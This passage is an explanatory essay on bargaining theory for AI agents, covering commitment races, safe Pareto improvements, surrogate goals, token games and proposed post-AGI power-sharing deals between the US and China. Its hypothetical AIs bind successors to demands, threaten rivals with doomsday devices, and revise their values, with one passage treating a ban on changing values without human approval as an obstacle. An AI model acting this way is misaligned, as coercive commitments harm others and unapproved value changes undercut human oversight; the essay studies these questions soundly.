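It is also fragile, because if one player's program contains an extra blank line, the two programs no longer match and both players defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program to find out what it will do. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. AIs from different developers would probably need something similar, since their code is unlikely to be identical.

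### Too many possible agreements

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that two players can use conditional commitments to support every outcome that is both feasible and individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some combination of actions, possibly chosen by lottery, produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee on their own. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs.

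In Ana and Ben's game of Chicken, each driver can limit their own loss to 1 by swerving. Conditional commitments can therefore support any division of a total loss of 1, whether Ana loses all of it, Ben loses all of it, or each loses half. The theorem even allows an arrangement in which they crash one time in 19 and both swerve the rest of the time, so that each loses 1 on average.

The drivers have plenty of ways to avoid a crash, but the theorem doesn't determine which they should choose. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why agreeing on one can be hard. Suppose someone suggests choosing at random who swerves. If each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, both will reject it. Each also has a reason to say they expect this, whatever they really think.

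Programs can therefore clash much as drivers do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, neither owner gets anything. Suppose each owner expects the other to submit a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives way to any program that never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way, so both owners submit one and the meeting doesn't happen. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because nothing they read can change what they do.

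### Two demands for 60 per cent

The same structure appears in an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which two AIs, A and B, each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. Suppose that a clash destroys the whole resource. If B learns of A's demand before making its own, B does best to accept 40 per cent. But B needs time to verify A's demand, and may lock in its own demand for 60 per cent before it has done so.

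As in Chicken, A should make the demand only if the chance that B has already made it is low enough, here below a third. If each AI puts the chance that the other has made the demand at 20 per cent, both make it and get nothing.

A could try to avoid a clash by demanding 60 per cent but accepting what is left if it finds that B has made an incompatible demand. If B has already locked in 60 per cent, A gets 40. But if B has yet to choose and can read A's commitment, B can demand 90 per cent, leaving A with 10. A could refuse to go below 40, but B would then demand 60, and A would do no better than if it had settled for 40 at the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each AI might therefore prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

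A's withdrawal rewards B for clashing. Suppose instead that, after a clash, A will accept an outcome in which each side gets 39 per cent and the remaining 22 per cent is wasted. B now loses slightly by clashing, because it could have had 40 per cent by accepting A's demand.

| A's commitment | A's share if B reads it before choosing | A's share if B has already locked in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Settle for 40 | 40 | 40 |
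| Demand 60 whatever happens | 60 | 0 |
| Demand 60, but withdraw after a clash | 10, if B then demands 90 | 40 |
| Demand 60, but after a clash accept 39 each | 60 | 39, if B's successor also accepts this |

The last commitment looks much better than the others, but its success depends on B. If B's successor can accept nothing below 60 per cent, it will refuse 39 per cent and the resource is lost. Both AIs have to include the fallback before they clash, and an AI that commits in a hurry may not think of it.

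### Keeping the demands and softening the conflict

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues define it formally for programs. Let p be the pair of programs that two agents would otherwise use, let f be a change that turns each program into a new one, and let Uᵢ(p) be agent i's payoff when the agents use p. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for both agents and every possible p, and at least one agent does strictly better for some p.

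The drivers who turned down a random choice disagreed about what would happen without it. They can agree to a safe Pareto improvement without settling that disagreement, because it helps, or at least does no harm, for every possible p, and so whichever of them is right.

One way to do this is with a renegotiation program. It makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other side also has such a program, it proposes a less destructive outcome. If the two proposals match, that outcome replaces the conflict.

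In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands that 50 per cent of the successor's values be its own. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130 per cent, so the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each side try to take over without using doomsday devices. They still fight, and one may lose everything, but both prefer this to the device going off, and neither has to accept that the other's demand was fair.

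The fallback could be milder than a fight. Two sides about to go to war over territory could hold a lottery for it instead, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning the war. The Center also suggests simulating the war and honouring the result, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

The other main method is a surrogate goal, which redirects threats towards something the target would mind losing less. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

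Suppose an AI has servers worth 10 to it. A rival demands 3 and threatens to destroy the servers, though the rival would lose 1 by doing so. The AI gives in to such threats 80 per cent of the time. On average, the AI loses 4.4 and the rival gains 2.2.

Now suppose the AI owns a statue that it doesn't care about, and commits to giving in to threats against the statue exactly as often as it would have given in to threats against the servers. The rival would lose only 0.9 by smashing the statue, so it threatens the statue instead. It makes the same demand and succeeds equally often. But when the AI refuses, it loses only a statue, so its average loss falls to 2.4. The rival gains 2.22, slightly more than before. It would have no reason to change its target if it lost as much by smashing the statue as by carrying out its threat against the servers.

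An AI that is unsure about ethics needs to word its commitment carefully. Suppose it reflects further and concludes that the servers matter twice as much as it had thought. If its policy on the statue still reflects the old value, the rival may do better by threatening the servers again. The AI would need to tie the policy to whatever it comes to value, rather than to a number it wrote down at the start.

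### Would each side agree to a fallback?

If everyone adopts the same safe Pareto improvement, nobody is worse off than they would have been with their original programs. But an agent might still refuse because it fears that a rival will bargain harder against anyone with a fallback. Two agents might also insist on different fallbacks, which would recreate the original problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer to both worries. In their scheme, each program computes what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands. If the result is inefficient, meaning another outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead. This set can depend on the other side's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both sides keep their original demands.

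Under certain assumptions, each player is provably willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is their worst payoff in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each owner, so they at least get to meet. In Chicken it is −1, so a driver who would have lost 10 in a crash loses no more than 1.

The argument is that a player risks nothing by adding the right outcomes to the set. Suppose Ana adds outcomes in which she loses at most 1 and Ben loses exactly 1. Ben could have lost just 1 by swerving, so her offer gives him no reason to hold out. If he rejects them all, she is no worse off for having offered them. If he reasons the same way, their sets overlap and they avoid the crash.

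This guarantee can be weak. If A and B can divide their resource in any proportion, one efficient division gives A nothing, so A's minimum is zero. The theorem then protects A only from conflicts that are worse than losing the whole resource, such as those involving a doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can have beliefs that keep them from doing better than the minimum.

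The assumptions are demanding too. The players submit their programs simultaneously, can read each other's code exactly and know each other's payoffs. Each must also be confident that the other won't punish them for having a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this is plausible because a rival would have little reason to treat someone worse for being willing to avoid a disaster. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a rival might only check whether the other side has any fallback, and push harder if it does.

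The Center's 2026 agenda, by DiGiovanni, also acknowledges that because the scheme offers the minimum unconditionally, a rival has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The agenda suggests offering the minimum only to rivals that don't do this. The fix looks straightforward, but the Center still wants to confirm formally that it works.

The assumption of simultaneous choice matters most for commitment races, because it rules out announcing a commitment first to influence the other side. Based on unpublished work, the Center says that the core of the argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but that it has to check this more carefully.

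### Softer conflict can encourage higher demands

Insured people sometimes take more risks, and agents with a fallback might do the same. In ordinary Chicken, Ana should commit only if the chance that Ben has already committed is below 1/10. If a fallback reduces the loss from a crash from 10 to 1, a crash is no worse for her than swerving, so she may as well dare every time. If Ben does too, each loses 1 in every meeting. Without the fallback, drivers who each committed one time in 19 would lose only about 0.53 on average.

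The fallback has made both drivers worse off, although it improved the outcome of every crash. It still counts as a safe Pareto improvement because the definition compares the same programs with and without the fallback, even if the drivers would have chosen different programs had they expected real crashes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that a rival might insist on before joining a scheme. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demand as it would have made if the other side hadn't joined. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demand as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that its rival would refuse the fallback, meets the first condition but not the second. The same is true of the drivers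 who dare every time because they expect a fallback.

It is unclear whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, agents may have to plan for it well before they bargain, and they would somehow have to show that expecting a milder conflict had not already made them bolder.

Caspar Oesterheld has raised a more general doubt, which the Center's agenda discusses. Even if a change improves on what agents would do by default, it is unclear why they should choose the improved default over an entirely different strategy. Ana might agree that losing 1 is better than losing 10 and still prefer to look for a strategy that makes Ben swerve.

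### Agreements that leave the incentives alone

Another approach improves every outcome while keeping the incentives the same. In a token game, players promise to take real actions that depend on what both of them announce, then announce moves that have no effect of their own. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement.

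| Choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second makes an announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| The first makes an announcement, the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The countries write their choices on pieces of paper and turn them over together. They then hold a lottery over real actions that gives each the average payoff in the last column. The extra value comes from options that neither country would choose on its own. Each could claim the whole seaway, including the other's established territory. If one does this with its navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of this outcome and a one-third chance of the same outcome with roles swapped gives averages of 5 and 2.

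Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for two navies, but their formula gives −4.) The countries therefore face the same choice as before on a different scale, and neither has any new reason to send its navy. This is why the agreement can't abolish war, and the countries still fight half the time if both write "navy".

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players never choose an option when another is better whatever the other player does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Given these assumptions, the players don't need to agree on what is fair or on how the original game would have gone. Others can also watch what the players do to check whether they kept their promises. AIs could therefore use token games even if they couldn't prove which code they were running, as long as something enforced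 the promises.

Token games of this kind can't help Ana and Ben. Unless they crash, their losses add up to 1, the lowest possible total. Any agreement that improved one driver's result when there is no crash would make the other's worse, and making only the crash less bad would change the incentives.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add agreements in which players can pay each other, destroy some of their own gains or trade with an outsider. Of these, trading with an outsider works in Chicken. Suppose Ana and Ben play a token game and promise that, if both announce "dare", both will actually swerve. Each will then lose 0.5 from swerving and pay 9.5 to whoever holds a financial contract, for a total loss of 10, the same as in a crash. They sell the contract to an outsider beforehand and split the money.

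If each driver dares one time in 19, the contract pays 19 about once in 361 games, so it is worth about 0.05. Each driver gains about 0.026 per game, and they never crash. The gain is small because they would rarely crash without the contract. The drivers also must not make other commitments before they sell the contract, because they could raise its price by making a clash more likely. In a commitment race, they might well have made some already.

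Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Adding payments to token games made improvements larger and available much more often. It also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, because payments let players argue over how to share the gains.

### What agents would have to decide early

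Safe Pareto improvements could have helped the two AIs that went to war over different standards of fairness. Each could have kept its own standard and added a milder fallback in case the other disagreed. An AI that was still unsure which standard was right could then make a provisional choice, since a mistake would probably harm it less than a war would.

But these methods don't remove the advantage of committing first. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees it as a strength that they preserve each side's bargaining power, because neither side then has to give anything up. An AI that could get a larger share by fixing its values can still get it. If a fallback also makes clashes less harmful, the AI risks less by making its demand early. The methods may therefore do little to slow a race, even though they reduce the damage it does.

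Surrogate goals might create a new reason to hurry, because they may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Suppose an AI plans to adopt the surrogate goal of protecting a statue, but not until next year. It knows that rivals will then threaten only the statue, so it risks little by making reckless demands now. Rivals that foresee this may refuse to threaten the statue in place of what the AI originally valued. If the AI adopts the surrogate goal first, it will already care about the statue when it makes its demands, so it will have a reason to be careful.

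This is a reason to settle one narrow policy early, which an AI can do without deciding between moral theories. It could commit to treating threats against a statue like threats against whatever it values, while still working out what it values. Fixing its values on one theory would be a poor substitute, because threats could then make it lose something it had permanently committed to caring about.

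Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals through the ban described earlier on changing values without human approval, if the AI could no longer reach a human. Taken literally, the ban would also stop an AI that was unsure about ethics from acting on its own reflection unless a human approved each change of mind. A renegotiation program would be easier to allow, because an AI can agree to a less destructive fallback without changing its goals.

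An AI could also close off these options itself by making a crude commitment too early, like the successor that can accept nothing below 60 per cent. The Center expects advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. But it isn't certain enough to rely on this, because skill at other tasks might not carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining.

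In April 2026 the Center announced plans to test current models for such mistakes. The tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. They would also check whether models misunderstand what counts as a safe Pareto improvement, are overconfident about unsettled questions, or fail to seek relevant information before committing when they have the time and tools. It planned to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other models.

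The agenda's only finding about models is anecdotal. The Center's researchers found them mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though useful for some conceptual tasks. Newer models may be better. The Center also warns that training AIs to avoid hasty commitments could backfire by making them too slow to make the commitments that safe Pareto improvements require.

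## A deal between two powers before either knows which will win

Some agreements have to be made early because they benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. An owner, for example, can insure a house only while nobody knows whether lightning will strike it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* builds on this example and makes the strongest case for committing early. It discusses agreements about who gets what after an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI. The usual advice is to put such decisions off until people know more and have thought harder about their values, but waiting to learn the outcome would rule out the deals that depend on not knowing it.

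### Half for certain, or an even chance of everything

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will be left with 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

Forethought assumes that both powers value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit scores 0 and 10,000 units score 4. The gamble scores 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The even split gives each side fifty times that amount.

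Each side would be as well off with 100 units as with the gamble, so a deal leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to divide. The surplus shrinks as one side becomes the favourite. If the favourite's chance of winning is p, the gamble scores 4p for it, the same as having 10⁴ᵖ units for certain. An even split scores about 3.7, so the favourite will accept one only if p is below 3.7/4, or about 0.92.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Gamble's worth to the favourite | Gamble's worth to the other side | Surplus from a deal | Would the favourite accept half? |
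|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

The two powers can reach some deal unless one is certain to win, but a favourite with a 99 per cent chance of winning would demand at least 91 per cent of everything.

The two sides can make a deal even if they disagree about the odds, because each compares the split with its own estimate of its chances. Both could be 90 per cent sure of winning and still prefer to take half.

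The result depends on how the powers value resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument, that both countries would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. A country that valued every unit equally, as the AI in the two-theory model did, would be indifferent between the two. In the example above, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to such a country, slightly more than the even split. The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 units, the gamble would be worth about 3,160 to a power that valued resources logarithmically, and a deal would be much less urgent.

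An agent that values every unit equally can still gain from an early deal by insuring a risk-averse agent against a bad outcome. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob are equally likely to get 100 units each, if future resources turn out to be plentiful, or 10 each, if they don't. Annie values every unit equally and Bob values them logarithmically. He agrees to give her 30 units in the good case, and she agrees to give him 8 in the bad one. The deal raises her average from 55 units to 66. Bob's gamble was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5.

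Forethought also gives outsiders a reason to want the two powers to share. A single winner could impose its values on everyone, right or wrong. With two powers, people could compare their systems, and each power could give way on questions that mattered more to the other. A morally uncertain person should probably prefer this to staking the whole future on one set of values.

### What it costs to wait

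Both sides can expect news that will change the odds, but they can't predict which side it will favour, because they would already have adjusted their estimates if they could. Suppose the odds are even today, and in a year both sides will learn that one of them has a 95 per cent chance of winning. Whichever side that is, the surplus will have fallen from 9,800 to 3,688, and the favourite will refuse an even split.

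Forethought proves that the surplus can only shrink on average. If the odds move closer to even, the surplus grows, but by less than it would shrink if the odds moved equally far in the other direction.

A short delay does much less harm than a long one, though. If the two sides divided the remaining surplus equally after the news, the favourite would get about 8,154 units and the other side about 1,846. An even chance of either amount is worth about 3,880 today. That is less than 5,000, but far more than the 100 that waiting until one side has won is worth. The powers could therefore take some time to think, as long as they could tell when the odds were about to become extreme.

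The two powers may disagree about whether to wait. If any deal would split the surplus equally, the weaker side would want to sign now, but the favourite might do better by holding out while its alternative to a deal improved. According to Forethought, the weaker side can solve this by offering the favourite a larger share now. Both can gain because signing early saves surplus that delay would destroy.

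### How this differs from a race

When Ana throws out her steering wheel, she gains at Ben's expense and doesn't need his consent. But a deal to share power binds neither side until both accept it, so neither gains by signing first, and both want it early for the same reason. Ana and Ben would both be better off if they learned more before committing, but the two powers can agree on half each because neither knows yet who will win.

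However, bargaining over the deal can itself become a commitment race. If each side is equally likely to win, both prefer any split between 1 and 99 per cent to gambling on the outcome. Either could bind itself to demand 60 per cent, leaving the other to choose between 40 per cent and no deal. If both did this, there would be no deal and they would be left with the gamble.

Logarithmic values make such demands less tempting. Having 6,000 units instead of 4,000 adds only 0.18 to a side's score, while a clash would cut the score from 3.78 to 2. A side should therefore demand 60 per cent only if it thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the other has already done the same. But the same values also make a power easy to exploit. If its rival has already committed to demanding 90 per cent, the power should accept the remaining 1,000 units, because the gamble is worth only 100 units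 to it.

### Bets on moral questions

An early deal can also depend on what people later conclude about ethics. In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben think there is a 10 per cent chance that totalism is correct. (Totalism is roughly the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing.) If it is, Ava can do 100 times as much good with each unit of resources, while Ben values resources the same either way. Each has 50 units. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his if totalism turns out to be correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it doesn't.

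| | Units if totalism is correct | Units if it isn't | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava without the deal | 50 | 50 | 545 |
| Ava with the deal | 100 | 44 | 1,039.6 |
| Ben without the deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben with the deal | 0 | 56 | 50.4 |

Ava and Ben have committed to who pays whom in each case. Neither has had to decide whether totalism is true, and both can keep changing their minds about it. The deal even depends on further reflection, because nobody gets paid until someone has reached a conclusion.

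An AI unsure between moral theories A and B could do something similar. If its resources would do far more good under B than under A, it could accept fewer resources if A proves right in return for more if B does. It wouldn't need to fix its values on either theory.

Ava can at most double her resources by trading with Ben, however important totalism would make them, because he has only 50 units to sell. With many trading partners, she could sell everything she would own if totalism were false. Her expected impact could then grow by a factor of at most ten, because totalism has a one in ten chance of being correct. In the example, it would grow by a factor of about 9.2. Two powers of similar size are in the same position as Ava and Ben, so such bets would multiply their influence much less than they could for a small group in a large market.

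The bet also gives both of them a stake in the answer, so neither should be the judge. Ben will lose 50 units if totalism wins, which gives him a reason to promote arguments against it, much as Armstrong's agents had a motive to interfere with how they learned their values.

### Who would judge the bet?

The simplest arbiter would be a wise friend whom both trust. If she reached a firm conclusion, the loser would hand over what it had promised, and if she never did, the deal would lapse. But few people have such a friend, and moral arguments are rarely strong enough to compel agreement.

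Forethought suggests using an AI instead. Ava and Ben would choose a developer they both roughly trusted, then agree on the question's wording, the date for asking it, and the tests of fairness and rigour that the model must pass. The model would review the state of the debate, reason for itself, and decide for one of them or cancel the deal. It would have no personal ties to either side, its biases might be easier to audit than a human's, and it might already have a reputation for answering similar questions fairly.

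As Forethought acknowledges, Ava and Ben would have to bargain over the model and the prompt. Whoever knew more about how a model tended to answer would have an advantage. Two great powers might find it even harder to agree, since neither would want a model trained by the other's companies.

The option to cancel matters because moral reflection may have no single endpoint. Two equally careful models might then reach opposite conclusions, and the payment would depend on which model the parties had picked. They could guard against this by asking several models and cancelling the bet unless their answers matched.

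### Signing before they are wise enough

The main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them well. Forethought is worried about people who later realise that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time, not people who regret a bet only because they lost it. The law stops children from taking on debt for much the same reason. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had little experience of share markets. They sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

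A power could make a similar mistake about its own values. Suppose one with an 80 per cent chance of winning accepts an even split because it values resources logarithmically. If further reflection persuades it that every unit matters equally, it will conclude that it gave up an expected 8,000 units for 5,000. How much extra resources matter to an agent that already has plenty is partly a moral question, so even a deal that only divides resources relies on a provisional moral judgment.

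Forethought considers admitting only people who can show they understand what they are giving up, though it expects disagreement over how much understanding to require. Its other safeguards limit the deal itself.

The powers could renegotiate in stages. Their first deal might cover only the resources they expected to be useful within 20 years, with the rest negotiated near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Negotiating in stages gives the powers time to reflect on their values and limits how long a mistake can last. But if one side has become a 95 per cent favourite to win by the time of the review, it will no longer accept half. Both sides can foresee this, so they may resume racing for a stronger position before the deal expires.

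A deal could also include a clause that voids it if a later judge finds it was unwise when made. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe surveys legal tools for similar problems. One of his examples is a long-term rental of a neon sign, which becomes useless to the renter when lights are banned at night during a war. He concludes that agreements meant to survive advanced AI may require the parties to accept some later decisions, within limits they set at the start.

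It is hard for the judge to tell bad reasoning from bad luck, and whoever loses by the deal always has a motive to claim bad reasoning. A power that had pulled ahead could use the clause to escape the deal. A voluntary clause also does little for reckless people, who are the least likely to ask for one.

A cap on stakes doesn't require anyone to judge wisdom. Forethought suggests, for example, that nobody could stake more than 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. How much a cap reduces the gains from trade depends on where those gains come from. If Ava and Ben could trade only a tenth as much, Ava's gain would fall from about 495 to 49. The two powers would lose much less of their gain, because most of it comes from avoiding near-total loss, and a small stake is enough for that. If the winner had to give the loser only a tenth of its 10,000 units, it would keep 9,000 and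 the loser would have 1,001. A power with logarithmic values would value an even chance of either outcome at about 3,000 units, compared with 100 if there were no deal.

The last safeguard limits deals to who owns what and leaves out how the owners will use it. Like the AI's open demand, this suits an agent that is unsure about ethics, and it is probably the safeguard that helps such an agent most. It is less useful if one side can't tolerate what the other might do with its half. Forethought also considers rules against harmful uses, such as building weapons, but every such rule settles part of a moral question early.

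### Once one side pulls ahead

Ava and Ben might be able to rely on a court, although Forethought notes that common law generally doesn't enforce promises of income from contracts that don't yet exist. But no court has power over the United States and China, and sanctions and a bad reputation would do little to deter a country that could take everything by breaking its word. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the winner will have no incentive to share once superintelligence exists.

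The two sides would therefore have to prevent either from reaching that point. They could agree to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, provided no single violation could be decisive. The Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to detect violations, and one of them limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

Logarithmic values would also help to enforce the deal. A power that has 5,000 units and could seize all 10,000 should try only if its chance of ending up with 1 is below about 7.5 per cent. If the deal lets it keep 9,000, the threshold is just over 1 per cent. So even a small chance of effective retaliation could deter a power from breaking the deal, but only if the other side discovers the violation in time to respond.

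*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning. The smaller the improvement, the more stable the agreement. An agreement that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe is also more stable, because a defector gives up that protection.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep acquiring computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could catch up by secretly resuming, which may leave the other less time to respond. In an illustrative scenario, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.74 months two years later. Once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, deterring a secret advance costs more than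 cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan's model also raises a problem for Forethought's argument. In the model, a trailing country with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A deal to share resources is worth most when the two sides are evenly matched, but that may also be when it is hardest to police.

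Forethought suggests that AI could allow new kinds of enforcement. Each side could put an AI in charge of retaliation, with instructions to respond in proportion even when that side no longer had anything to gain. Or each could install a system that would damage its own side if that side broke the deal. Both ideas work only if the rival can check what the system would do. The two powers could also build a neutral, AI-controlled military together, or merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not.

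A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the author's summary of the paper, would prefer that the two countries build one superintelligence together and align it to "the good". This would also solve the enforcement problem, but it would fix the values of the countries' shared successor early, unless "the good" meant whatever further reflection supported. Another commenter would much prefer that the countries agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely.

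Some agents might not need an early deal. A commenter on the summary's LessWrong version suggests that they could think things through after one of them has won and then share, as if they had all bought insurance. An updateless winner might do this for the same reason that Alice pays the stranger after the coin lands heads. The commenter would still allow early deals, as long as this arrangement replaced them if it worked. But the loser would be relying on the winner to be this kind of agent, and might not learn whether it was until after losing.

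Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, though it wasn't clear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, that agreement would rule out both automatic retaliation and an AI-controlled military to enforce a deal.
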